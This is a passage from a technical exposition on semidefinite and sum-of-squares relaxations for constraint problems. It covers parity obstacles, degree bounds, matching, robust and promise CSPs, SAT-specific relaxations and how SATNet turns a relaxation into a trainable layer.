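One number for the triple x, y, z removes the contradiction between the even and odd equations. Let t be the average product of the labels of x, y and z. With true as +1, the product of three labels is −1 when an even number are true and +1 when an odd number are. The even equation then scores (1 − t)/2 and the odd equation (1 + t)/2, so their total is always 1. Degree 3 adds triples to the pairs of degree 2. The hierarchy usually goes up in even steps (2, 4, 6 and so on) because squares have even degree,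 so in practice the contradiction disappears at degree 4.

The four-equation system also needs degree 4, this time for its products of four labels. Suppose every equation had a perfect score. Then a + b + c = 0 would make the average of the product abc equal to −1, so the unit vector for the group bc would be opposite to the one for a. Similarly, a + d + e = 0 would make the vector for de opposite to the one for a. The vectors for bc and de would therefore coincide, making the average of bcde equal to 1. That average is also the inner product of the vectors for bd and ce, so these would coincide too. But b + d + f = 0 would make the vector for bd opposite to the one for f, while c + e + f = 1 would make the vector for ce equal to the one for f, so the vectors for bd and ce would be opposite. This contradiction shows that the four equations can't all have perfect scores, so the degree-4 optimum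 is below 4.

This argument follows the steps of ordinary addition. Adding the first two equations gives b + c + d + e = 0, which has four variables, and adding the other two to that gives a contradiction. A relaxation can reproduce any derivation of this kind in which no intermediate equation has more variables than the relaxation's degree.

### The price of a higher degree

With n variables, Lee and colleagues put the number of rows in the degree-d program's matrix at no more than about n to the power d/2, so the matrix has at most about nᵈ entries. This is polynomial for any fixed degree, but it soon becomes impractical as the degree rises. A Sudoku written with 729 true-or-false variables needs a matrix with 730 rows at degree 2. Degree 4 adds a row for each pair of variables, for a total of 266,086 rows, and storing the full matrix at eight bytes per entry takes about 566 gigabytes.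 Degree 6 requires more than 64 million rows.

Degree 2n always closes the gap. If c is the true optimum, c − f is never negative, so it is the square of some function, and any function of the n labels can be written as a polynomial of degree at most n. But the matrix at degree 2n has a row for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the variables. The linear counterpart, the Sherali–Adams hierarchy, grows similarly. Bun gives roughly m·nᵈ constraints at level d for a program that starts with m.

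Some simple facts require high-degree proofs. Suppose an odd number m of points are all joined to one another. A split with s points on one side cuts s(m − s) edges, which is at most (m² − 1)/4. A degree-2 proof gives only the bound m²/4, which is too large by a quarter of an edge. A theorem by Dima Grigoriev, which Lee and colleagues use in their proofs, implies that no sum-of-squares proof of the exact bound has degree below m + 1. The triangle is the case m = 3. With 101 points, the degree-2 bound is 2,550.25, while the true maximum is 2,550 and proving it requires degree at least 102.

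2,550.25 is an excellent approximation, and because a cut has a whole number of edges, rounding it down gives the exact answer. Bun describes a family of methods called cutting planes that includes this step as a rule. When the quantities on one side of an inequality must be whole numbers, the rule rounds the other side down. Applying it once gives the exact answer here, which sums of squares can reach only at a degree larger than the number of points.

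### Random parity systems

The quarter-edge error matters little, but other gaps stay large at high degree. Random parity equations on n variables are an example. Each equation involves three randomly chosen variables and has a randomly chosen right-hand side, so any fixed assignment satisfies it with probability 1/2. With enough equations, none of the 2ⁿ assignments will satisfy much more than half of them. For 1,000 variables and 140,000 equations, a standard bound on sums of independent coin flips limits the chance that any assignment satisfies at least 55 per cent of the equations to about one in a thousand.

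Grigoriev in 2001 and Grant Schoenebeck in 2008 proved that sums of squares give almost all such systems a perfect score, even when the degree is a fixed fraction of n. The fraction depends on the number of equations per variable. At that degree, the matrix has exponentially many rows.

This follows from how the equations overlap. In the four-equation system, every variable appeared twice and cancelled. In a large random system, any collection of equations that is not too big contains many variables that appear in only one equation, and these remain when the equations are added. Deriving 0 = 1 requires a collection in which every variable cancels, so that collection must be big. A derivation that adds two earlier results at a time must pass through a medium-sized collection before reaching the big one. The sum of that medium-sized collection contains a fixed fraction of the n variables, so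 a derivation restricted to equations with fewer variables cannot reach the contradiction.

The remaining step is to find a relaxed solution with a perfect score. A product of labels is settled if a derivation using equations on at most d variables fixes its sign. The relaxed solution sets the average of each settled product to its sign and the average of every other product to 0. Two groups of variables then get equal or opposite vectors if their combined product is settled, and orthogonal vectors otherwise. The signs are consistent because no such derivation reaches a contradiction. Each equation in the system fixes the sign of its own product, so every equation gets a perfect score. The orthogonal vectors for the even and odd equations come from the same construction at degree 2, where no single variable or pair is settled.

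The result carries over to random 3-SAT, because a three-literal clause is true whenever an odd number of its literals are true. If we replace each clause with the parity equation that requires an odd number of true literals, the relaxed solution that satisfies all the equations also satisfies all the clauses. But in a random formula with many clauses per variable, no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses. Barak and colleagues note that Madhur Tulsiani extended such results to other families of constraints, again at a level of the hierarchy proportional to n.

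### Gaussian elimination

It is easy to decide whether a parity system has a solution, because Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for linear equations, also works modulo 2. Each step takes one equation and adds it to every other equation that contains a chosen one of its variables, which cancels that variable from them. The next step does the same with another equation. If this produces 0 = 1, the system is contradictory; otherwise, the remaining equations give a solution. For the even and odd equations, a single addition gives 0 = 1. A computer can process a few thousand equations in a thousand variables in a fraction of a second.

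Elimination handles wide equations easily. It stores an equation on 500 variables as one row of zeros and ones, which takes no more space than an equation on three. To use the same equation, the sum-of-squares hierarchy must include every group of 500 variables. Its perfect score for a contradictory parity system is therefore a failure of the method on an easy problem.

This holds only for the question of whether all the equations can be true together. If a system has a solution and we flip the right-hand side of one equation in a hundred, elimination will almost always report a contradiction, which is correct but doesn't help to find the assignment that satisfies the other 99 per cent. Håstad proved that for nearly satisfiable systems of this kind, it is NP-hard even to find an assignment that satisfies noticeably more than half of the equations. The relaxation's bound is useless on both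 versions of the problem, but a fast alternative exists only for the exact version.

3-SAT now has an algorithm that is faster than a high-degree relaxation, though still slow. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's October algorithm as a polynomial factor times 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n), for clauses of any fixed length. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A sum-of-squares program of degree proportional to n is exponentially large in n, so for large enough random formulas the algorithm takes less time than writing the program down. The refutation doesn't affect the lower bounds of Grigoriev and Schoenebeck, which are theorems about particular programs and assume neither the hypothesis nor that P differs from NP.

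### Semidefinite programs of every kind

Lee and colleagues proved that for CSPs, no semidefinite program outside the hierarchy does better at the same size. If degree-d sums of squares fail to achieve some level of approximation on even one instance, then any semidefinite relaxation that achieves it for n variables must have size at least a constant times (n/log n)^(d/4). So if no constant degree achieves that level, no polynomial size does either.

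Since constant-degree sums of squares cannot beat 7/8 on MAX-3SAT, no family of polynomial-size semidefinite relaxations can. Lee and colleagues' full result also covers sizes that grow slightly faster than any polynomial. For each relaxation within their size limit and each number s above 7/8, there is a formula that gets a perfect score from the relaxation even though at most a fraction s of its clauses can be satisfied at once.

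Their broad definition of a relaxation allows the set of relaxed solutions to depend on the number of variables but not on the formula, which affects only the score to be maximised. Without this restriction, a designer could solve each formula in advance and build the answer into the program.

The argument starts from a small formula on m variables for which no sum-of-squares proof of degree d exists. A relaxation for n variables has to handle a copy of this formula on every choice of m of the n variables. Lee and colleagues use techniques from quantum information theory and online learning to show that if the relaxation is small, low-degree sums of squares can approximate its proofs on some of these choices. This contradicts the choice of formula, so the relaxation cannot be small.

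Håstad's theorem also gives a limit of 7/8, and it covers every polynomial-time algorithm, but it assumes that P differs from NP. The result of Lee and colleagues holds without that assumption but covers only semidefinite programs. For the largest cut, the two kinds of result can be combined. Lee and colleagues showed that if any polynomial-size family of semidefinite programs beat the Goemans-Williamson ratio of 0.878, some constant degree of the hierarchy would beat it too. A constant degree takes polynomial time, so by the hardness proof of October 2026, P would then equal NP.

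### Perfect matching

MAX-3SAT and the largest cut are hard for every known method, so it is not very surprising that small semidefinite programs fail on them. Perfect matching, however, can be solved efficiently. The problem is to pair off all the points of a graph so that an edge joins the two points in each pair. In 1965 Jack Edmonds published an efficient algorithm for finding the largest possible matching. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, recounts that Edmonds had to stop in the middle of the paper to work out what "efficient" should mean. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, calls the algorithm a major discovery and much more sophisticated than the one for the simpler case in which the points form two sides and every pair takes one point from each.

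To turn matching into a convex problem, we can represent each perfect matching as a list with a 1 for every edge it uses and a 0 for every other edge. The convex hull of these lists is a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A linear program over this polytope could find the minimum-weight matching if the polytope had a short description.

A perfect matching pairs off all the points of a graph along its edges. The obvious relaxation lets each edge take any weight from 0 to 1 and requires the weights at each point to add up to 1. This is too loose. In a graph made of two separate triangles, giving every edge a weight of 1/2 meets these requirements, even though a triangle's three points can't be paired off. Edmonds showed that the relaxation becomes exact if we add one inequality for every group with an odd number of points, requiring the edges that leave the group to have a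 total weight of at least 1. This rules out the example, since no edges leave either triangle. However, the number of odd groups grows exponentially with the number of points.

Adding variables can sometimes shorten a polytope's description, by making the polytope a projection of a simpler shape in more dimensions. Thomas Rothvoß proved that linear descriptions of the matching polytope need exponentially many inequalities even with added variables. In 2015, *The matching problem has no small symmetric SDP* showed that a semidefinite program for matching must also have exponential size if it treats all points alike. OpenAI's October 2026 release includes a result for semidefinite programs in general, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists as "Exponential semidefinite complexity of perfect matching". This result is stronger than Rothvoß's theorem because the smallest semidefinite description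 is never larger than the smallest linear one (Bhardwaj 2026, *Rank-sensitive vertex bounds for semidefinite lifts*).

Even so, convex methods can solve matching. In 1982 Manfred Padberg and M. R. Rao showed how to find an odd group whose inequality a proposed solution violates, if there is one, without checking every group. An algorithm can therefore start with a few inequalities and add others only as needed. The exponential lower bounds apply to programs written out in full beforehand. SATNet solves a program of this kind, with a size fixed before training.

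Parity is again the obstacle, since each of the two triangles has an odd number of points. Austrin and Risse (2022), in *Perfect Matching in Random Graphs is as Hard as Tseitin*, studied sparse random graphs with an odd number of points, where every point has the same number of edges. No such graph has a perfect matching, because pairing always uses an even number of points. Yet they showed that a sum-of-squares proof of this needs degree at least a constant times n/log n, where n is the number of points.

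### Whether practical problems are kinder

Proving that 101 points can't be paired off is not a practical use for a solver. Recht thinks complexity theory is perhaps the best example of a field that becomes absorbed in puzzles of its own making and forgets the problems that led to them. SAT gives some support to his complaint, because it is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve formulas with huge numbers of variables. They use conflict-driven clause learning, in which a solver guesses values and, whenever a guess leads to a contradiction, records a new clause that prevents the same mistake. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that no version of the October algorithm will ever beat these solvers in practice, whatever its theoretical running time.

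Large gaps also occur in instances that nobody contrived, although the objection is right that we can infer little about a particular formula from a worst-case gap. The random systems of Grigoriev and Schoenebeck, for example, are typical of their kind. In 2012, Barak and colleagues proposed that, on random instances of any CSP with enough constraints, no polynomial-time method can prove a noticeably better bound than the basic SDP. Gaussian elimination doesn't refute this, because finding a contradiction in a parity system proves only that at least one equation must fail, when in fact nearly half must. The hardness of the matching problem doesn't depend on randomness. *Refuting Perfect Matchings in Spectral Expanders is Hard* (Biswas and Nenadov, 2025) studies the problem for spectral expanders, a class of well-connected graphs that includes many non-random ones.

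Practical formulas aren't random either. They have structure that a solver can exploit, and some may well have no gap. But in many applications that structure includes parity. Checksums and error-correcting codes consist of parity equations, and ciphers and addition circuits add bits modulo 2. Clause learning is also slow on large contradictory parity systems, for much the same reason that low-degree sums of squares fail on them. CryptoMiniSat, a solver designed with cryptographic problems in mind, therefore looks for parity constraints and applies Gaussian elimination to them.

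The gap can often be checked directly for a single instance. If the relaxed optimum is lower than the number of constraints, they can't all be satisfied. If some assignment matches the relaxed optimum, that assignment is the best possible and the gap is zero. Both conclusions hold however badly the relaxation performs on other instances, provided the solver's numerical error is small enough. But when the relaxed score is perfect and nobody has found an assignment that matches it, the constraints may be satisfiable, like the even equation alone, or contradictory, like the even and odd equations together.

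## Which rules a semidefinite relaxation handles without loss

For some kinds of constraint, a perfect relaxed score guarantees that a solution exists, though for parity equations it doesn't show whether one exists. *SDPs and Robust Satisfiability of Promise CSP* (Brakensiek, Guruswami and Sandeep) says that the basic SDP decides a CSP if, on every instance where the relaxation can satisfy all the constraints, some true assignment can too. The relaxation is then exact for that class of constraints.

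Exactness applies to every instance in the class, but it guarantees only that a perfect relaxed score implies a perfect true solution. For example, if the two ends of every edge must differ, a perfect score forces the vectors at those ends to point in opposite directions. The vectors in each connected part of the graph then lie on one line, and their two directions split the vertices into two groups so that every edge is cut. The basic SDP is therefore exact for this constraint, even though it has a gap of 0.5 on the Petersen graph, where no split cuts every edge.

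### Drawing consequences on small groups

The following six clauses use four variables, and each pair of variables appears in exactly one clause:

(a or b), (not b or c), (not c or a), (not a or d), (not d or b), (not c or not d)

Each clause is an implication. The first means that if a is false, b is true. Then c is true, and so a is true, which is a contradiction. If a is true, then d, b and c are true in turn, and the last clause makes d false, which is also a contradiction. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable, though setting every variable to true breaks only one clause.

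A simple procedure can find such contradictions. For every pair of variables, it keeps a list of the combinations of values still possible. It looks at three variables at a time and deletes a combination for two of them if no value of the third is compatible with it. It repeats this until nothing changes. If a list becomes empty, there is no solution.

A class of constraints has bounded width if, for some fixed k and l, a procedure of this kind detects every unsolvable instance by keeping lists for groups of up to k variables and checking groups of up to l. Barto and Kozik (2015) report in *Robustly Solvable Constraint Satisfaction Problems* that if any fixed k and l are enough, then keeping lists for pairs and checking triples is enough, provided the procedure also checks each longer constraint as a whole.

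2-SAT and Horn-SAT both have bounded width. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a negation. A typical clause is (not x or not y or z), which means that x and y together imply z. Following forced values solves Horn-SAT, and Anjos and Vieira (2017) note in *On Semidefinite Least Squares and Minimal Unsatisfiability* that even the linear relaxation is exact for it. To see why, suppose the linear relaxation gives every clause a full score. If x and y both have the value 1, the clause above can have a full score only if z is also 1. Setting variables with value 1 to true and all others to false therefore satisfies every clause.

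Parity equations on three variables do not have bounded width. In the contradictory system of four equations from the previous section, any two variables in an equation can take all four combinations of values, because the third can always be set to satisfy the equation. The procedure with pairs and triples therefore deletes nothing. Using larger groups would reveal that contradiction, but for any fixed group size there are larger contradictory systems that the procedure fails to detect.

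Linear equations are the only obstacle, in the sense that every class without bounded width can simulate them. Brady recounts that Feder and Vardi conjectured in the 1990s that every such class can simulate a problem that requires counting. Barto and Kozik, and independently Bulatov, later proved this, and the only counting problems needed are linear equations over a finite abelian group. Thapper and Živný (2016) showed in *The limits of SDP relaxations for general-valued CSPs* that stronger semidefinite programs don't remove the obstacle. For every class without bounded width, an exact sum-of-squares relaxation needs a degree proportional to the number of variables, and no semidefinite relaxation of polynomial size is exact.

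### How the vectors expose a 2-SAT contradiction

With these six clauses, we can see what the vectors contribute by dropping them and keeping only a probability distribution for each clause. All six clauses can then have perfect scores. Each clause splits its probability equally between two combinations of values that satisfy it, so that every variable is true with probability one half. For (not b or c), the two combinations are "both true" and "both false". The distributions are consistent with each other because no two clauses share a pair of variables, so they only have to agree on the probability that each single variable is true.

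With vectors this is impossible. For a literal p, let T(p) be the basic SDP's vector for "p is true", whose squared length is the probability of p. If p implies q, the combination "p true, q false" has probability 0, so T(p)·T(not q) = 0. Since T(q) and T(not q) add up to the truth vector v₀,

T(p)·T(q) = T(p)·v₀ = the squared length of T(p)

The inner product of two vectors is never greater than the product of their lengths, so T(q) is at least as long as T(p). If their lengths are equal, the vectors are the same.

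The six clauses contain this cycle of implications:

a → d → b → c → not d → not a → b → c → a

The lengths can't decrease along the cycle, and they must return to their starting value, so they are all equal and all the vectors are the same. This means T(d) = T(not d). But these two vectors are always at right angles, so both would have to be zero, which is impossible because they must add up to v₀. The relaxed optimum is therefore below 6. Every unsatisfiable 2-SAT formula has a cycle that passes through some variable and its negation, so the same argument proves exactness for all of 2-SAT.

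### When a few constraints must fail

Real instances may contain errors, and local propagation handles them no better than Gaussian elimination does. If a single clause is corrupted, local propagation may show only that no solution exists. In 1998 Uri Zwick asked for algorithms that tolerate such errors. A class of constraints is robustly solvable if there is a polynomial-time algorithm that, given any instance where some assignment satisfies all but a fraction ε of the constraints, finds an assignment that satisfies all but a fraction g(ε), where g(ε) goes to 0 as ε does.

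For the largest cut, g(ε) is of order √ε because of the geometry of random planes. If an edge has a relaxed score of 1 − ε, its two vectors are about 2√ε radians short of pointing in opposite directions, so a random plane fails to separate them with probability about 0.64√ε. When ε is 1 per cent, the probability is about 6.4 per cent.

Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev achieved the same order for 2-SAT. Brakensiek, Ciardo and colleagues (2026), in *New Algorithms and Hardness Results for Robust Satisfiability of (Promise) CSPs*, use a version of their rounding that makes variable i true if

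vᵢ·(v₀ + √ε r) ≥ 0

where r is a random vector with independent, normally distributed coordinates. With v₀ alone, this would be thresholding, and with r alone it would be a random plane. Because √ε is small, the random part affects mainly variables that are close to a tie, and it decides them jointly.

The semidefinite relaxation handles Horn-SAT much less well once clauses have three literals. An example that Brakensiek and colleagues take from Guruswami and Zhou shows how small errors grow. It has eleven pairs of variables, from x₁ and y₁ to x₁₁ and y₁₁. Two clauses require x₁ and y₁ to be true. Twenty more require both variables in each later pair to be true whenever both variables in the previous pair are, and a last clause requires x₁₁ to be false. At most 22 of these 23 clauses can hold at once.

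In the linear relaxation, let x₁ and y₁ fall short of 1 by 1/1024, and let the shortfall double with each later pair. If both premises of an implication fall short by s, its score is s + s + (1 − 2s) = 1, so it counts as fully satisfied. By the eleventh pair the value has fallen to 0, as the last clause requires. The relaxation loses only 2/1024 of a clause in total, or 0.0085 per cent of the 23 clauses, while every assignment of true or false to the variables violates at least one clause, or 4.3 per cent. Each further pair adds two clauses and halves the relaxed loss ε, so the true loss shrinks only like 1/log(1/ε). Guruswami and Zhou proved a gap of this kind for the semidefinite relaxation too.

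| Constraints | Best guaranteed loss when a fraction ε must fail |
|---|---|
| Horn clauses with at most two literals | about 2ε |
| Largest cut, 2-SAT | order √ε |
| Horn clauses with three or more literals, up to a fixed length | order 1/log(1/ε) |
| Parity equations on three variables | about 1/2 |

Reducing ε from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent divides √ε by ten but only halves 1/log(1/ε). The limits in the first three rows originally depended on the Unique Games Conjecture. Since its proof in October, they depend only on P ≠ NP.

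Guruswami and Zhou conjectured that, for ordinary CSPs, the robustly solvable classes are exactly those of bounded width, meaning those that local propagation solves. Dalmau and Krokhin proved that a class without bounded width has no robust algorithm unless P = NP, because it can simulate the linear equations in Håstad's theorem. Barto and Kozik proved the other direction by rounding a semidefinite program, with a loss of order log log(1/ε)/log(1/ε) for every bounded-width class. Brakensiek, Guruswami and Sandeep add that, by a theorem of Thapper and Živný, the bounded-width classes are also exactly those for which the basic SDP is exact.

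The way solutions combine helps explain this. If an odd number of assignments each satisfy a 2-SAT formula, their majority vote also satisfies it. Solutions of parity equations combine by addition modulo 2, so the sum of any three solutions is a solution. Changing one vote in a thousand rarely changes a majority, but it always changes a sum modulo 2. Brakensiek, Guruswami and Sandeep regard the majority's stability under noise as a crucial difference between the two.

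Barto and Kozik's theorem assumes a fixed, finite list of constraint types, which also limits the length of a constraint. In *Robust Approximation and the Arity Barrier at Width Two*, Benedetto Proença, Encz and Mastrolilli (2026) removed that limit for certain linear inequalities, such as "at most one of these k variables is true". For these inequalities, the majority vote of any three solutions is also a solution. They found that the best possible loss is of order √(ε log k), so no single guarantee covers all lengths. Zwick's algorithm for Horn clauses, however, has a guarantee that does not depend on clause length.

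### Promise problems

In a promise CSP, each constraint has a strict form and a loose form. Some assignment is guaranteed to satisfy all the strict forms, and the task is to find one that satisfies all the loose forms. For example, the strict form may require exactly one of three variables to be true, and the loose form only that the three are not all equal. Deciding whether the strict forms can all be satisfied is NP-complete, and so is deciding this for the loose forms, but the promise problem is solvable in polynomial time.

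The basic SDP solves it. A perfect score on the strict constraint for x, y and z means that T(x), T(y) and T(z) are at right angles and add up to v₀. Choose a random vector r at right angles to v₀. The inner products of r with the three vectors add up to v₀·r = 0, so they can't all be positive or all be negative. We can therefore set a variable to true if its inner product is positive and false if it is negative. An inner product is zero only for variables that the relaxation already fixes as true or false, and these keep their values.

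This problem is robustly solvable, but Atserias and Dalmau showed that it does not have bounded width, so the equivalence between the two properties for ordinary CSPs does not extend to promise problems. Brakensiek, Guruswami and Sandeep conjecture that a promise problem is robustly solvable if and only if the basic SDP is exact for it. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, Raghavendra's theorem implies that robust solvability requires exactness. Their paper leaves open whether exactness always gives a robust algorithm.

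For true-or-false variables, Brakensiek, Ciardo and colleagues (2026) obtain a loss of order √ε for every promise problem in which strict solutions combine by majority vote into loose ones. For the one-in-three problem with negated variables, they show that the loss is at least of order 1/log(1/ε). They also consider adding constraints that two variables be equal. If every constraint can hold, we can merge the equal variables, but if some must fail, we don't know which equalities to trust. They prove that a class with loss f(ε) remains robust after such constraints are added, with a loss of order at most f(ε^(1/6)).

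Barto, Hadek and Zhuk (2026), in *Toward a Uniform Algorithm and Uniform Reduction for Constraint Problems*, show that for several hierarchies of algorithms, whether a given level solves a promise problem depends only on how the problem's solutions combine. They also construct a hierarchy of vector relaxations that use arithmetic modulo a prime p instead of real numbers. Its p-th level solves linear equations modulo p², so the difficulty with parity comes from using real numbers in the vectors.

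### Relaxations built for SAT itself

Goemans and Williamson wanted good assignments. De Klerk, van Maaren and Warners (1999), in *Relaxations of the Satisfiability Problem using Semidefinite Programming*, wanted proofs that no satisfying assignment exists. Their relaxation is called GAP, which should not be confused with the integrality gap. Count each true literal in a clause as +1 and each false one as −1, and let s be the total. A satisfied clause with k literals obeys

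(s − 1)² ≤ (k − 1)²

and a broken one, with s = −k, does not. GAP multiplies out the square and replaces products of variables with inner products of vectors. If no vectors meet all the resulting conditions, the formula is unsatisfiable. The quadratic penalty that Wang and Kolter use for longer clauses is the left side minus the right, divided by 4k.

GAP is exact for 2-SAT, and it can also refute some formulas with longer clauses. For example, it can refute a formula saying that four cells in a Sudoku row hold only the digits 1, 2 and 3. Each cell has a three-literal clause requiring one of these digits, and two-literal clauses prevent two cells from holding the same digit. Unit propagation finds no forced values, and the linear relaxation can satisfy every clause by setting all variables to one half, so neither detects the contradiction.

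For one digit, consider the four vectors for "this cell holds the digit". Let L be the length of their sum and P the sum of their squared lengths, which is the digit's total probability over the four cells. The two-literal clauses keep each pair of these vectors at least 90 degrees apart, so L² ≤ P. P is also the inner product of their sum with v₀, so P ≤ L. Hence P ≤ 1. The total probability over all three digits is therefore at most 3, but for four cells it must be at least 4.

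This is a case of the pigeonhole principle, which says that h + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only h holes. De Klerk and colleagues showed that GAP refutes all such formulas in polynomial time, although Haken had proved that resolution, the standard method of deriving new clauses from old ones, needs exponential time. GAP also proves that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. This is a matching problem like those in the previous section, but the contradiction comes from counting rather than parity, because 32 squares of one colour would have to pair with 30 of the other.

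However, GAP cannot refute any formula whose clauses all have at least three literals. If all the vectors, including v₀, are orthogonal to one another, the relaxed value of s² is k and that of s is 0. The condition becomes k ≤ k(k − 2), which holds whenever k is at least 3. GAP therefore accepts even the formula containing all eight three-literal clauses on three variables, which no assignment satisfies.

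Treating each clause more accurately does not fix this. The basic SDP represents three-literal clauses exactly, but the orthogonal vectors that give parity equations a perfect score also give these clauses a perfect score, because a clause with an odd number of true literals is always satisfied.

De Klerk and colleagues suggested using GAP inside a search, where fixing some variables shortens clauses to two literals, but they expected this to take a lot of computation. They also tried rounding a modified version of the relaxation on random three-literal formulas with 100 variables. Rounding by a threshold satisfied more clauses than rounding with a random plane, but an ordinary local search did better than both.

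Miguel Anjos therefore added vectors for products of variables. *An Improved Semidefinite Programming Relaxation for the Satisfiability Problem* (2002) introduced one of these larger relaxations for detecting unsatisfiability, and *On Semidefinite Programming Relaxations for the Satisfiability Problem* compares three whose size grows only linearly with the 3-SAT formula. One of them, R₂, has one row for truth, one for each variable, and one for each triple of variables that appears in a clause. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, R₂ needs at most 531 rows, while the full degree-4 relaxation needs 5,051. R₂ rejects the eight clauses on three variables because they now share one set of numbers, and the probabilities of breaking the eight clauses must add up to 1.

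A solution to R₂ also proves the formula satisfiable if its matrix has rank at most two. A solution of higher rank does not settle whether the formula is satisfiable, and standard interior-point solvers tend to return matrices of the highest possible rank. Products of variables can still be useful in practice. Sinjorgo and Sotirov used a sum-of-squares relaxation with selected pair products inside a search that solved three previously unsolved MAX-3-SAT instances from a 2016 solver competition.

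### The same rules in another form

Exactness depends on how we write the rules as well as on what they mean. We can replace the clause (a or b) with (a or b or e) and (a or b or not e), where e is a new variable, without changing which values of a and b are allowed. Doing the same to all six clauses of the 2-SAT example, with a new variable each time, gives twelve clauses of three literals. The new formula is still unsatisfiable, but GAP and the basic SDP accept it, although both refuted the original.

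The values given in an input can also turn a hard case into an easy one. If the input fixes any two of the six variables in the contradictory system of four parity equations, then after we follow any forced values, each remaining equation has at most two variables. The remaining system therefore belongs to 2-SAT, and the basic SDP detects the contradiction. If the input fixes one variable or none, the SDP can give every equation a perfect score and so misses the contradiction. Tests that always fixed two variables would not reveal this failure.

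## How a semidefinite relaxation becomes a trainable layer

SATNet starts from solved examples, whereas the relaxations described so far start from a written formula. Wang, Donti and colleagues designed it as a layer that takes the values of some true-or-false variables and fills in the others by solving a semidefinite program. In Sudoku, a printed digit fixes the nine variables of its cell, one as true and eight as false, and the layer fills in the rest.

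### Clauses as rows of numbers

The layer's trainable weights form a matrix S. When S describes an actual formula, each row is a clause and each column a variable. An entry is 1 if the variable appears unnegated in the clause, −1 if negated and 0 if absent. An extra column, for the truth vector v₀, has −1 in every row. Each row then gives a signed sum of vectors, such as v₁ − v₂ − v₀ for the clause (x₁ or not x₂). The layer looks for unit vectors that minimise the total squared length of these sums.

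This is Wang and Kolter's quadratic penalty without its constant term. For the clause (x₁ or x₂), the signed sum is v₁ + v₂ − v₀. If all the vectors lie on one line, the sum has length 3 when both variables are false and 1 otherwise, so its squared length is 9 or 1. Dividing by 8 and subtracting 1/8 turns these into the correct penalties of 1 and 0. For a clause with n literals the divisor is 4n, and dividing the row by √(4n) beforehand has the same effect.

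Expanding the squares leaves only dot products of pairs of vectors. The weight on vᵢ·vⱼ is the inner product of columns i and j of S, so the objective depends on S only through the matrix C = SᵀS. A positive weight in C pushes two vectors apart, and a negative one pulls them together.

### One update by hand

The layer treats each input z, a number between 0 and 1, as the probability that a variable is true. It first turns z into a unit vector at 180 × (1 − z) degrees to the truth vector v₀. A true variable gets v₀, a false one gets −v₀, and a variable with z = 1/2 gets a random vector perpendicular to v₀. These vectors then stay fixed.

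The unknown variables start with random unit vectors, and the layer updates them one at a time. With all the other vectors held still, the objective depends on an unknown vector v only through v·g, where g is the sum of the other vectors multiplied by their weights in C. The unit vector that makes v·g smallest points directly away from g:

v = −g/|g|

The layer repeats this for every unknown variable until the vectors stop changing. *The Mixing method* (Wang, Chang and Kolter, 2017) developed the procedure for semidefinite programs whose only constraints are that the vectors have length 1. The procedure has no step size to tune, and no update can make the objective worse.

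In the earlier clause (x₁ or x₂), with x₁ known and x₂ unknown, g is v₁ − v₀, leaving out the common factor of 1/8. If x₁ is false, v₁ = −v₀, so g = −2v₀ and the update sets v₂ = v₀, which correctly makes x₂ true.

If x₁ is true, then g = v₀ − v₀ = 0. There is no direction to point away from, so *The Mixing method* leaves x₂'s random starting vector unchanged. Either value of x₂ satisfies the clause, but the layer's output for x₂ is arbitrary.

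If x₁ has probability 1/2, v₁ is at right angles to v₀, and the update places v₂ at 45 degrees to v₀. The layer converts a vector v into a probability with the formula

arccos(−v·v₀)/π

which is the chance that a random plane leaves v on the same side as the truth vector. At 45 degrees this is 0.75. Ordinary probability gives the same answer if x₂ has to be true whenever x₁ is false and depends on a coin flip otherwise. For an input z strictly between 0 and 1, both calculations give 1 − z/2.

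When neither variable is known, repeated updates move the two vectors to 60 degrees on either side of v₀, the arrangement that earlier gave this clause a score of 1.125. Each output is then 2/3. Rounding with a random plane produces each of the three satisfying assignments with equal probability, whereas thresholding the outputs always makes both variables true.

### The gradient through the solution

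Training requires the rate at which each output probability changes with each weight. Wang, Donti and colleagues get these rates by differentiating the condition that holds once the updates have settled, |g|v = −g for every unknown variable, rather than by recording every update and working backwards through them. If a weight changes slightly, the vectors must turn to keep all these equations true. This gives a system of linear equations for how each vector turns, and a second coordinate descent, much like the first, solves it.

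The two-variable clause shows what the gradient does. Suppose x₁ has probability 1/2 and its entry in the row is w instead of 1. The update then sets v₂ to the direction of v₀ − wv₁, and the output is 1 − arctan(w)/π. At w = 1, the output is 0.75 and its derivative with respect to w is about −0.16, so training reduces w if the correct answer is "true". At w = 0.9, the output has risen to 0.767, but the row no longer describes a clause.

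If x₁ is known to be false, v₂ equals v₀ for every w above −1, so the gradient is zero. In general, when all the inputs are exactly true or false, the layer can learn only if some unknown vectors lie off the line through v₀, which means the relaxed solution corresponds to no truth assignment.

### Auxiliary variables

The objective handles variables only in pairs, but some rules involve more than two at a time. SATNet can therefore include auxiliary variables with no assigned meaning. These are always unknown, and training does not compare their values with any target. Wang, Donti and colleagues liken them to a computer's register memory.

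Suppose an even number of the variables a, b and c must be true, so that c is the exclusive or (XOR) of a and b. No quadratic objective in these three variables alone can express this rule. It would need a term that multiplies all three labels together, and without one the even and odd combinations have the same average score. With one auxiliary variable d, a single row is enough:

v_a + v_b + v_c − 2v_d + v₀

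If d takes the better of its two values, the squared length is 0 for every even combination and 4 for every odd one. When a and b are known, the squared length in the relaxation can also reach 0 only if c is correct. For example, if a and b are both true, the sum is 3v₀ + v_c − 2v_d. This is 0 only if 3v₀ + v_c has length 2, which requires v_c = −v₀.

When none of the three is known, v_a, v_b, v_c and v₀ can be mutually orthogonal. Their sum then has length 2, so setting v_d to half that sum also makes the total zero. The same orthogonal vectors gave parity equations a perfect score in the basic SDP.

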